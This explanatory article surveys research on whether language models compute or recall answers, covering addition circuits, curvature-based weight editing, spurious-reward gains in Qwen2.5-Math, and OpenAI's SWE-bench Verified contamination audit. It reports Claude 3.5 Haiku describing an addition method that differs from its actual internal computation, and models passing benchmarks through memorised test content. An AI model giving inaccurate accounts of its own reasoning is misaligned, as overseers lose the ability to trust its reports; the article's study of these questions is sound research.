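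The researchers call the feature for 6 and 9 a "lookup table" feature because it works like an entry in a stored table of one-digit sums. The model has memorised this table in the everyday sense, but no particular training example supplied the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The model also uses the entry outside ordinary sums. The feature was active in a list of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes had begun at minute 6, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the model predicted the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it in the citation with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, so the model was using the entry to produce the year.

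### The model's account of its method

The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it had got 95. It described the school method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. When they traced the one-word answer, they found the same features as before, including the estimate of the sum's size, which the model's description had left out. The researchers think the model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

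An account given after the answer cannot have affected it, but working written before the answer can, because the model takes its earlier tokens as input. If it has written that 6 + 9 makes 15 and that it carries 1, the next digit may depend on that 1. The Claude example is therefore weak evidence about whether a model uses its written steps. It is more relevant to the calculation inside a single step, which the model has to do in its internal states however much it writes.

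### Why rarely used weights look flat

Merullo and colleagues compared OLMo 2 7B's written working on arithmetic before and after removing some of its weights. They aimed to remove the weights the model uses for recitation, and used the curvature of the loss to look for them.

Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorised example has high curvature, because even a small change to the weights it depends on spoils the recitation. When the loss is averaged over many examples, the directions used for memorisation have low curvature instead. Suppose that moving the weights in direction A affects only one example in 1,000, with a curvature of 200 for that example, while direction B has a curvature of 3 for every example. The averages are 0.2 for A and 3 for B, so A looks much flatter, although it is far sharper for the one example that depends on it. Memorised passages tend to depend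 on different directions, so their curvature does not add up in any single direction. A mechanism that most texts need has moderate curvature for all of those texts, so its average is higher.

Average curvature therefore measures how widely the model uses a direction. It does not show what the direction is for.

### Removing the flat directions

The researchers estimated average curvature from about 20 million tokens of training text with K-FAC, the same approximation that influence functions use. For each weight matrix W, K-FAC's table for the inputs gives a set of directions v<sub>j</sub>, each with a strength μ<sub>j</sub>, and its table for the output gradients gives a set of directions u<sub>i</sub> with strengths λ<sub>i</sub>. The matrix is then a sum of components, one for every pair of directions:

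W = sum over all i and j of C<sub>ij</sub> u<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup>, where C<sub>ij</sub> = u<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>Wv<sub>j</sub>

Each component maps the part of the input along v<sub>j</sub> to the direction u<sub>i</sub>, with strength C<sub>ij</sub>. Its estimated curvature is λ<sub>i</sub> × μ<sub>j</sub>.

The edit ranks the components by curvature, keeps those with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets C<sub>ij</sub> to zero for the rest. For example, if the output strengths are 4 and 1 and the input strengths are 5 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 20, 5, 4 and 1, which total 30. Keeping 60% of the total requires at least 18, so the edit keeps the first component and removes the other three.

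In OLMo 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the best version kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. The calculation does not require knowing which passages the model has memorised, but Merullo and colleagues used known memorised passages to choose the layers and the percentage.

### What the edited model lost

Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on memorised passages that the researchers had kept out of this tuning, and from 99.9% to 16.1% on 512 historical quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. The passages had not disappeared completely, since slightly changing the prompts doubled the average length of the match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

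The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Kind of task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on the rarer kinds of facts. On the names of companies' chief executives, it fell by 78% of its original level, while on countries' largest cities it changed by only a few points. The curvature argument predicts this pattern if more texts depend on the common facts.

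The ranges in the table come from a selection of tests, and the full results are less clear-cut. Scores fell from 62.4% to 39.6% on a test of counting objects, and from 70.8% to 62.4% on one of following directions. Both tests can require some addition, so they may belong with mathematics. Otherwise, the loss was quite specific to mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score stayed at about 26%.

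### The same steps and a different total

One GSM8K question shows the loss of arithmetic ability in written working. It asks for the total number of sheep if Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model wrote that Charleston has 4 × 20 = 80 sheep, Toulouse has 2 × 80 = 160, and the total is 20 + 80 + 160 = 260. The edited model wrote the same words up to the last equals sign, then gave 220.

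The two models' text is identical up to the total, so the difference must come from how they carried out the final addition, which the working does not show. A reader who saw only the original answer would find three correct steps and could not tell whether the model had calculated 260 or retrieved it. The edited model could still do some arithmetic, since it got both multiplications right, and it could still work out which numbers to add.

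This is a single chosen example, and Merullo and colleagues say not all of the edited model's answers stayed so close to the originals. In a plain-language summary, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, their company Goodfire says similar cases suggest that calculation errors are the main reason for the lower mathematics scores.

### Stored sums or specialised weights

Goodfire compares the lost arithmetic to the multiplication tables that people learn by heart. On this reading, the model had memorised sums or parts of sums, and the edit deleted them along with the recited passages.

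The other reading is that exact calculation needs precise machinery that most text doesn't require, since few tokens in ordinary web pages are the results of sums. Even a general method of addition would matter for few examples and look flat on average, so the edit would remove it too. Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about which reading is right.

A comparison with an alternative edit, BalancedSubnet, gives some evidence. BalancedSubnet starts from a list of memorised passages and learns which weights to switch off so that the model stops reproducing them but still predicts other text well.

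| Test | Original model | BalancedSubnet | Curvature edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation of training passages | 99.9% | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| Recitation of quotations | 99.9% | 60.0% | 16.1% |
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 61.0% | 44.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 27.2% | 11.6% |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 23.4% | 22.6% | 15.8% |

A model can evidently lose almost all its ability to recite certain passages and keep most of its arithmetic, so the two do not depend on exactly the same weights. But BalancedSubnet also left most of the quotations intact, and it may have left stored sums intact in the same way. A more direct test would compare sums that are common in OLMo 2's training data with rare ones, as the researchers did for facts. If the model had stored its sums one by one, the edit should damage the rare ones more.

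### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four models, including Llama 3 8B, as they solved problems such as 226 − 68. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they argue that models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each narrow down the answer. Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads bring the numbers to the last token and that feed-forward blocks in the middle and upper layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough to get most problems right.

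Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and raised the scores of answers that fitted it. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. If a second neuron raised the scores of answers ending in 8, and a third raised those of answers between 140 and 165, only 158 would fit all three patterns. The researchers listed such rules and used a program to compare them with the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The program matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule.

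Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On sums the rule applied to, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell by less on other sums. This would be hard to explain if the models stored every sum separately, because the damage depended on properties that many sums share. They conclude that the models neither memorise all the sums nor follow a robust algorithm.

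The evidence that the model doesn't use an algorithm is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't use a table of sums. The researchers drew up their list of rules by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this imposes human categories on the model. A neuron that responds to the last digit matches a rule on the list, but it could also be part of an algorithm. Their analysis of errors does not settle this either. Sums that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than sums it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support.

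### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe such a method in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three models, including GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B from the earlier study, and found that the models represent a number by its position on several circles and along a line, which together form a kind of helix. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 36 share a position, so this circle represents the last digit. On the circle with period 100, every number from 0 to 99 has its own position. Two further circles have periods 2 and 5.

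Adding then works like moving the hand of a clock. To add 59 to 36 on the period-10 circle, the hand starts at 6 and moves on 9 places, which takes it past the top to 5. On the period-100 circle, it starts at 36 and moves on 59 places to 95. In terms of angles, a number a on a circle with period T sits at 2πa/T, and the angle for a + b is the sum of the angles for a and b. A model could calculate the new position with the identity

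cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

To test whether GPT-J uses these circles, the researchers changed the first number in a sum, then patched in a reconstruction of the state for the original number, built from only the line and the four circles (the helix). This raised the original answer's score 86% as much as patching in the real state did. A reconstruction fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the state did roughly as much damage as removing the whole state.

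This is good evidence that the model uses the circles to add. It is less certain how it combines two positions into a third, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that calculation. They also say that a model may use other methods alongside the clock, and the evidence for the clock was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

The two accounts overlap. A neuron that favours sums ending in 5 is a heuristic in one and marks a position on the period-10 circle in the other. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), a study of a related task, notes that a model may use both heuristics and exact calculation.

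### Twenty-eight neurons that add

The strongest evidence so far supports a combination of both accounts. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model added 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for an ordinary sum, and later converted 14 to February. They had expected it to count around a circle of 12 months.

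Patching in both directions supported this. Copying the part of the model's state that carries the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February. Copying from a question about months into an ordinary sum made it answer with the hidden total, or that total plus 100, in over 60% of cases. When the model got a months question wrong, such as 20 months after October, patching still recovered the right total (here 30) 63% of the time, so the mistake must often have come from converting the total to a month.

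The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that feed-forward block. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the block lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond at regular intervals as the sum increases. Two of them respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Each neuron looks like one of Nikankin's heuristics, but together the neurons in a group represent a position on a circle with the matching period, much as in the clock account.

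A model could use the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours because it looks up 6 + 8 in a stored table for all these tasks. The regular pattern across sums is better evidence against a table, because a list of separately memorised answers would not easily explain neurons that each respond to every fifth or tenth sum.

These results also make it more plausible that the OLMo 2 edit removed specialised machinery rather than stored sums. If so few neurons do most of the adding in one block, and the model rarely uses them for ordinary prose, the weights around them could easily look flat on average. But Feucht and colleagues, who include Merullo, studied a different model and warn that other models may not share the mechanism. The link remains a guess until someone checks whether the curvature edit removes neurons of this kind from OLMo 2.

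### Longer sums and written carries

Each number in these studies was small enough to be a single token or a word, so it is unclear how far the method extends. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that a general addition circuit is a reason to trust a model on sums it has not seen, as long as that circuit still controls its answers. This condition may be hard to meet. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that a version of Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned on arithmetic collapsed in accuracy on longer numbers, even when its internal representation of the digits improved. Word problems like the one about sheep add another difficulty. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that a circuit earlier researchers had found for simple sums failed on word problems and code.

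Written working should help most with long sums, because a model can write down a carry and read it later. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested this on sums of two, four and six digits, comparing three versions of Olmo 3 7B taken after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and RLVR. Few of the four- and six-digit sums appeared in the public post-training data, although the model may have seen some in pretraining.

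Probes could read the carries from the model's internal states, but changing those states rarely had the predicted effect. Dalton used 64 pairs of sums in which switching a carry between 0 and 1 should change only one digit of the answer. Swapping the part of the state that seemed to hold the carry produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases after fine-tuning and 12.5% after RLVR. Copying whole states at selected positions never produced the predicted answer. The model may spread the carry over many states, or it may not use the representation that the probes found.

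The written steps had clearer effects. Dalton gave each version of the model working written by another version and asked for the final answer. The RLVR version's working led to more correct answers than the other two versions' working, whichever version received it, so the answers depended at least partly on the text. Writing out the working had a more modest benefit. Among finished answers, it raised the RLVR version's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points over answering directly. The gains for the other versions were not statistically significant, but neither was the difference between the gains after RLVR and after fine-tuning.

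Dalton also blocked the model's attention to one written step at a time and measured how much its later predictions changed. Steps that applied a carry mattered more after preference tuning and RLVR than after fine-tuning, while headings and restatements of the problem mattered little in any version. Preference tuning made the model more sensitive to the carry steps without a comparable gain in accuracy, so a step can influence the answer without making it more likely to be right. A written carry can be part of the calculation, unlike Claude's account of 36 + 59, but it does not show how the model added the digits that produced it.

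## Circuits behind memorised mathematics answers in Qwen2.5-Math

Addition follows a known procedure, so researchers know roughly what to look for inside a model that adds. A memorised answer to a whole mathematics problem is harder to recognise, because the model usually writes out some working before answering. Much of the research on such answers concerns Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open Alibaba model specialised for mathematics. In 2025, researchers found that its score on MATH-500 rose sharply after RLVR even when the rewards were random or wrong.

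### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math on a separate set of mathematics questions and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before this training. They varied only the rule for giving rewards.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
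| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Training with random or wrong rewards barely improved Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. It also barely improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the model.

Part of the gain probably reflects a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than those models got in official or standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when tested properly. A model that has only learned to put its answer in the expected format can seem to have improved at mathematics.

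It is still odd that random rewards push a model in any consistent direction. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question, then raises the probability of tokens in above-average answers and lowers it for tokens in below-average ones. With random rewards, these pushes should cancel out. But GRPO also has a clipping rule: once a token's probability has moved more than about 20% from its old value, only pushes back toward that value count.

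Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a numerical example in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping can act on it from both sides. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can affect it, so the net effect is to raise its probability. Random rewards would strengthen the tokens the model already strongly favours.

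Shao and colleagues give the same explanation, and without clipping their runs did not reliably improve. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that other researchers dispute this explanation, arguing that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that strong models from other families improve too. Even if clipping is the cause, that doesn't show whether the model favoured stored answers or a good way of working.

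### Completing questions from their opening words

Wu and colleagues suspected stored answers. They gave models the first 60% of each question and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the rest exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (American competition questions) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
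| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

This is a version of the prefix test, and the result is hard to explain without memorisation. The model failed on the two newest tests, and Llama's low score on MATH-500 shows that most of the questions cannot be predicted from their openings. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Alibaba acknowledged in its report on the model that contamination was possible because MATH's training and test questions are so similar.

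The test is better evidence of stored questions than of stored answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, but a model that can recite the rest of a question can then solve it. In one example, the related model Qwen2.5-7B received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks when 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect nth power, and wrote a solution ending in the correct answer, 7. It could have memorised the solution too, but it might also have counted the divisors of 24 greater than 1.

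### Training on new arithmetic

Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems to test what spurious rewards do without contamination. The problems used whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five calculation steps, and separately on 700 with ten, keeping another 300 of each kind for testing. Since the answers often had many decimal places, the reward depended on how close the model's answer was to the correct one.

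Accurate rewards steadily improved performance beyond the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave unstable results, with at most small gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than mathematical ability.

The experiment shows that random rewards don't improve the model on every kind of mathematics, but the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than contamination. A long calculation with decimals leaves little choice of method, while a MATH-500 problem might become much easier if the model sets it out differently. So random rewards could help on MATH-500 by encouraging a better method, and fail on the new problems because no better method is available. A cleaner comparison would use new questions of the same type and difficulty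 as MATH-500.

### A proposed retrieval circuit

If the model had already stored the answers, it is unclear why it did not give them before the training. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for an explanation inside the model by comparing the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on spurious rewards. They called a question "leaked" if only the trained model got it right, and "stable" if both models did.

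Yan and colleagues propose that the training activates a circuit with two parts. Feed-forward blocks in layers 18–20 of 28, which they call the functional anchor, trigger the retrieval of a memorised answer. Layers 21 and above, which they call the structural adapters, then adapt the internal state so that the answer can reach the output.

Yan and colleagues' first clue was a change in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a model that gives every token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. During 150 steps of training on wrong answers, perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while perplexity on the full text, including the questions, rose. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model was learning a shortcut from question to answer, which weakened its general ability to model language.

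The rise in perplexity needs no such explanation, because RLVR does not train a model to predict questions. It also occurred in Llama and OLMo, and Dai and colleagues found that Qwen2-7B became worse at predicting reference solutions even after RLVR with correct rewards. The fall on answers occurred only in Qwen, but Qwen was also the model that improved. A model that gets better at a test usually gives the correct answers a higher probability, however it arrives at them.

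To locate the circuit, Yan and colleagues used path patching, here a form of activation patching between two models. They copied states from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy returned. Copying from feed-forward blocks worked better than copying from attention heads. Accuracy was high when they copied at any layer from the early ones up to layer 20, and dropped at layer 21. This result doesn't single out layers 18–20, since earlier layers did about as well.

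The evidence for the adapters comes from replacing each feed-forward matrix with an uninformative one and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. For two of the three matrices, the effect peaked at layers 21–22. Yan and colleagues conclude that training changed these layers the most. But the test measures how much the predictions depend on a matrix, and they may have depended on it just as much before training.

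### Reading one answer layer by layer

Yan and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's readout to its intermediate layers, to see when an answer first appears. One MATH-500 question asks for a + b if the solution of −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 is a < x < b. The solution is −1 < x < 5, so the answer is 4. They sampled one run that ended in 4 and one that ended in 3.

In the successful run, an early signal appeared at layer 19 and faded at layers 21–22, then layer 23 pushed strongly towards "4". In the failed run, layers 23–25 still pushed towards "4", but the signal at layer 19 was weaker. The researchers infer that the later layers hold the memorised answer and that layer 19 determines whether the model retrieves it.

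The written working suggests a simpler explanation. In the successful run, the model solved the inequality correctly, wrote −1 + 5 = 4, and then wrote a short Python program with the output 4. "4" was therefore already in the text to copy when the model gave its final answer. In the failed run, its program added 1 to the lower limit but not to the upper one. This left −1 and 4, which add up to 3, the output the model wrote. The wrong answer therefore follows from this mistake, and the push towards "4" might come from the uncorrected upper limit, which is also in the text.

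One pair of runs cannot rule out a stored answer, but this pair looks more like calculation than failed retrieval. A better test would stop the model from writing intermediate steps, as other researchers have done with Qwen2.5-Math.

### Resetting and scaling the circuit

In the strongest test of the proposed circuit, Yan and colleagues restored the original feed-forward weights in selected layers of the trained model, or kept the trained weights only in those layers and restored all the others. The table gives accuracy on the leaked questions.

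| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Only layers 21–22 kept | 80% | 32% |
| Only layers 18–20 kept | – | 42% |
| Only layers 18–22 kept | – | 46% |
| Original model | 78% | 50% |

Restoring layers 18–20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. The improvement therefore depends partly on how training changed those layers. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, restoring the same layers lowered accuracy on 38 leaked questions from 39.5% to 2.6%.

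The circuit was not sufficient, however. With the trained weights kept only in layers 18–22, the model scored 46% on MinervaMath, below the original model's 50%. If these layers contained the whole mechanism, the score should have been close to 88%.

In the bottom row, the original model answered 78% of the leaked questions correctly, although these are supposed to be questions it got wrong. The difference may come from random sampling or from another way of prompting the model. Either way, the model could already answer many of these questions before the training. The samples also seem small. Every score is an even number, which would fit sets of 50 questions, so the 12-point drop may amount to six answers.

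Yan and colleagues then tried to control the circuit directly. In each layer they chose ten neurons and multiplied their activity by a factor between 0 and 3. On the contaminated tests, suppressing the neurons in layer 18 lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and amplifying them raised it by 4.4, while the clean test showed no consistent pattern. But their selection method favoured neurons that promote the correct answer's tokens. Amplifying such neurons could help the model give that answer whether it had memorised it or worked it out.

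In the last experiment, the researchers intervened only on suspicious questions. A probe at layer 19 scored each question, and if the score was high enough, they halved the activity of 50 neurons in that layer.

| Questions | Times the intervention was triggered | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, leaked | 79 of 128 | 100%, 85.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30%, 30% |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21%, 21% |
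| OlymMATH, easy | 0 of 100 | 7%, 7% |
| OmniMATH | 3 of 100 | 36%, 35% |

Yan and colleagues describe this as a way to audit suspicious gains without harming performance on new benchmarks. The unchanged scores on those benchmarks are no evidence that the intervention leaves reasoning intact, because the researchers hardly ever applied it to the new questions. On MATH-500, they had selected questions that the trained model got right, so accuracy could not rise. The intervention made 19 of the 128 answers wrong.

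### Contaminated and clean tests

These interventions show that some correct answers depend on particular parts of the model. They do not establish that those parts retrieve stored answers, or that the model had to see the test questions in training to answer them correctly. The case for retrieval therefore depends on the difference between contaminated and clean tests.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because MinervaMath may not be contaminated. Yan and colleagues treat it as contaminated and LiveMathBench as clean, but in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of MinervaMath questions, close to its 0% on LiveMathBench. Yan and colleagues chose MinervaMath because its scores changed so much under spurious rewards, which is the effect that contamination is supposed to explain. If MinervaMath is clean, its 16-point drop is evidence that layers 18–20 also matter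 for questions the model has not memorised.

LiveMathBench is also harder than MATH-500, as the trained model's score of only 21% shows. Accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70% in the restoring experiments, which Yan and colleagues cite as evidence that the circuit is specific to contaminated data. But the pattern reversed within LiveMathBench, where changing the layers affected the stable questions more than those that had improved. The researchers attribute this to differences between the two groups of questions. The same objection applies to MATH-500, where leaked and stable questions may also differ in difficulty or in the method they need.

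Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B showed no sign of the circuit, but they also improved little or not at all, so there was little for a circuit to explain. Qwen3-8B is more informative because it could complete test questions and did improve. Its later layers showed a similar peak, at layer 33, but patching did not produce the expected pattern in the middle layers, and the results looked more like those for Llama and OLMo. Yan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B relies less on contaminated data, and they limit their claim about the anchor to the Qwen2.5 family. These results leave open whether contamination alone is enough to produce the circuit, which could be tested by training a Llama model on planted MATH-500 questions.

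### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues instead propose that spurious rewards strengthen useful habits the model already has. Their main example is writing Python code to solve a problem without being able to run it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of its answers without code. After training with random rewards, it used code in up to 95.6% of answers. Averaged over the rewards, questions on which the model switched from ordinary language to code accounted for 58.3% of the total gain.

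They also tested whether the code itself helped. Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, which is most of the gain from random rewards. The same opening made Llama and OLMo models worse.

Python use does not explain all of the gains from these rewards. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from answers containing Python, rewarding the required format no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers still produced the full gain on MATH-500. They suggest that other changes in the model's output, such as less repetition, also contributed.

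Wu and colleagues reply that random rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers rather than encourage a habit such as coding. They point out that its answers before and after training resemble each other much more on MATH-500 than on the new arithmetic problems. This is compatible with retrieval, but a model may also use similar wording each time it solves a familiar type of problem.

The two explanations may overlap. The model kept its accuracy when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar questions, which a stored answer could not explain. But it stopped using code when they retold a question with a different story, so its use of code seems tied to familiar wording. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, by a contributor to the Shao study, suggests that Alibaba trained the model on near-copies of MATH questions with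 different numbers. The completion test indicates that the model had also seen many of the original questions. Such training could have taught it both particular solutions and a general habit of solving these problems in code.

Newer work reduces the need to explain the Qwen gains by stored answers. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. Adding a short instruction to solve a maths problem sharply changed the outcome, although there was no problem to solve. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The prompt can apparently elicit useful behaviour that random updates then reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* still describes the cause of the Qwen gains as an open question, partly because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings.

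There is good evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stored many test questions and that spurious rewards made it write more code. The evidence that it retrieves stored answers through layers 18–20 is much weaker.

### When the explainer remembers the circuit

Memorisation can also affect the system that produces an explanation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what the components of a known circuit do. The agent designed experiments such as activation patching, read the results and revised its hypotheses. Its explanations of six circuits often matched those that human researchers had already published.

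One of them is a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit without giving it experimental results or web access. It listed specific attention heads and their published roles, including head 9 in layer 9, which copies the right name to the end of the sentence. During the actual analysis, Claude never said it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms. They also contained mistakes, so unfamiliar wording and imperfect results would not have ruled out recall.

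To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers mixed each result with a shuffled copy:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

If Claude were only recalling the circuit, its accuracy should hardly fall as α rises. Accuracy changed little up to α = 0.7 but fell substantially above that. A simpler system, which received all the results at once and could not run further experiments, showed the same pattern. Haklay and colleagues conclude that memorisation alone cannot explain the performance.

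The stable results at moderate noise are harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 80% of its attention and another word 5%, and shuffling swaps the two. At α = 0.7, "Mary" gets 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 5% = 27.5%, and the other word gets 57.5%. The noisy result misleadingly favours the other word in this sentence, but shuffling favours a different word each time, so the right name could still stand out over several sentences. Claude might have recovered the pattern by comparing sentences, or filled it in from memory.

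The drop at high noise shows that the explanations depended on the data, but Claude could still have used the results to decide which remembered role fitted each head. Swapping the roles of the heads in a modified model would test this, because an agent working from memory would give the published roles and be wrong. Even a circuit that Claude has not memorised may be easy to guess. For a task that involves tracking which object is in which box, Claude did not recall the published heads, but from one example sentence it described a procedure much like the published one.

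## Remembered facts in a reasoning trace on SWE-bench Verified

Companies keep the weights of their strongest commercial models private, so outsiders cannot patch or probe these models the way researchers did with Qwen2.5-Math. They can only study the text the models write, including any reasoning trace the company shows. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Part of its evidence for contamination was a remark in a model's reasoning trace.

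### How the benchmark works

Each task comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects, such as the web framework Django. The model gets the text of the report and the project's code from before the developers fixed the problem, and has to change the code. The changed code must then pass every hidden test. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the rest of the software still works.

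The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had many unfair tasks. For the Verified version, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. The projects and the developers' fixes are public. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78.9% of the 500 fixes are in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. A model trained on such a collection has been exposed to most of the answers, although this doesn't show that it stored or used them.

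### Thirty-one nearly impossible tasks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description did not specify. For example, one task asks for a diagram tool to read type hints, but its tests import a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution fails if it gives the function any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. One such task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

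GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Passing an unfair test can be better evidence of memory than passing a fair one, because programming skill alone isn't enough to determine which name the developers chose, though a model can sometimes guess it. Luck could also account for part of the 31, because the audit selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, which may include some that it solved occasionally.

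### The edit_only line

OpenAI's example from these tasks involves a Django feature that shows several forms on one page, each for a different database record. The task is to add a way to let visitors edit existing records but not add new ones. The hidden tests turn this on with a parameter (a named option) called edit_only, which the description does not specify.

In its reasoning trace, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had an edit_only parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It noted that it was working on a development version of Django 4.1, which might predate the parameter, and decided to implement it. It also wrote that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

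The line in the trace supports the claim that GPT-5.2 had stored a fact about a later version of Django and had it available during the task, even if the trace isn't a faithful account of how the model arrived at its fix. A model that was inventing a name would be unlikely to include when Django introduced it. The absence of such a line would be much weaker evidence that the model hadn't stored the fact, because a trace can omit what shaped the answer.

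GPT-5.2 could have guessed the name, however. In the feature request behind the task, *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, Graham complains that Django has no way to create an "edit only" view. The benchmark gives models the original text of such requests, so GPT-5.2's prompt probably included those two words, and Python programmers usually join words with an underscore. Still, other names were just as natural. Rav (2016) proposed can_create in a message of the same title to Django's developers, and another developer later suggested can_add.

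The version number adds little evidence of memorisation. If a parameter is missing from a development version of 4.1, the earliest release that could introduce it is 4.1, so the model could have guessed "4.1 or 4.2" without remembering the release. OpenAI says the model correctly identified 4.1, but the model wrote only "4.1 or 4.2".

### Where the name came from and whether it mattered

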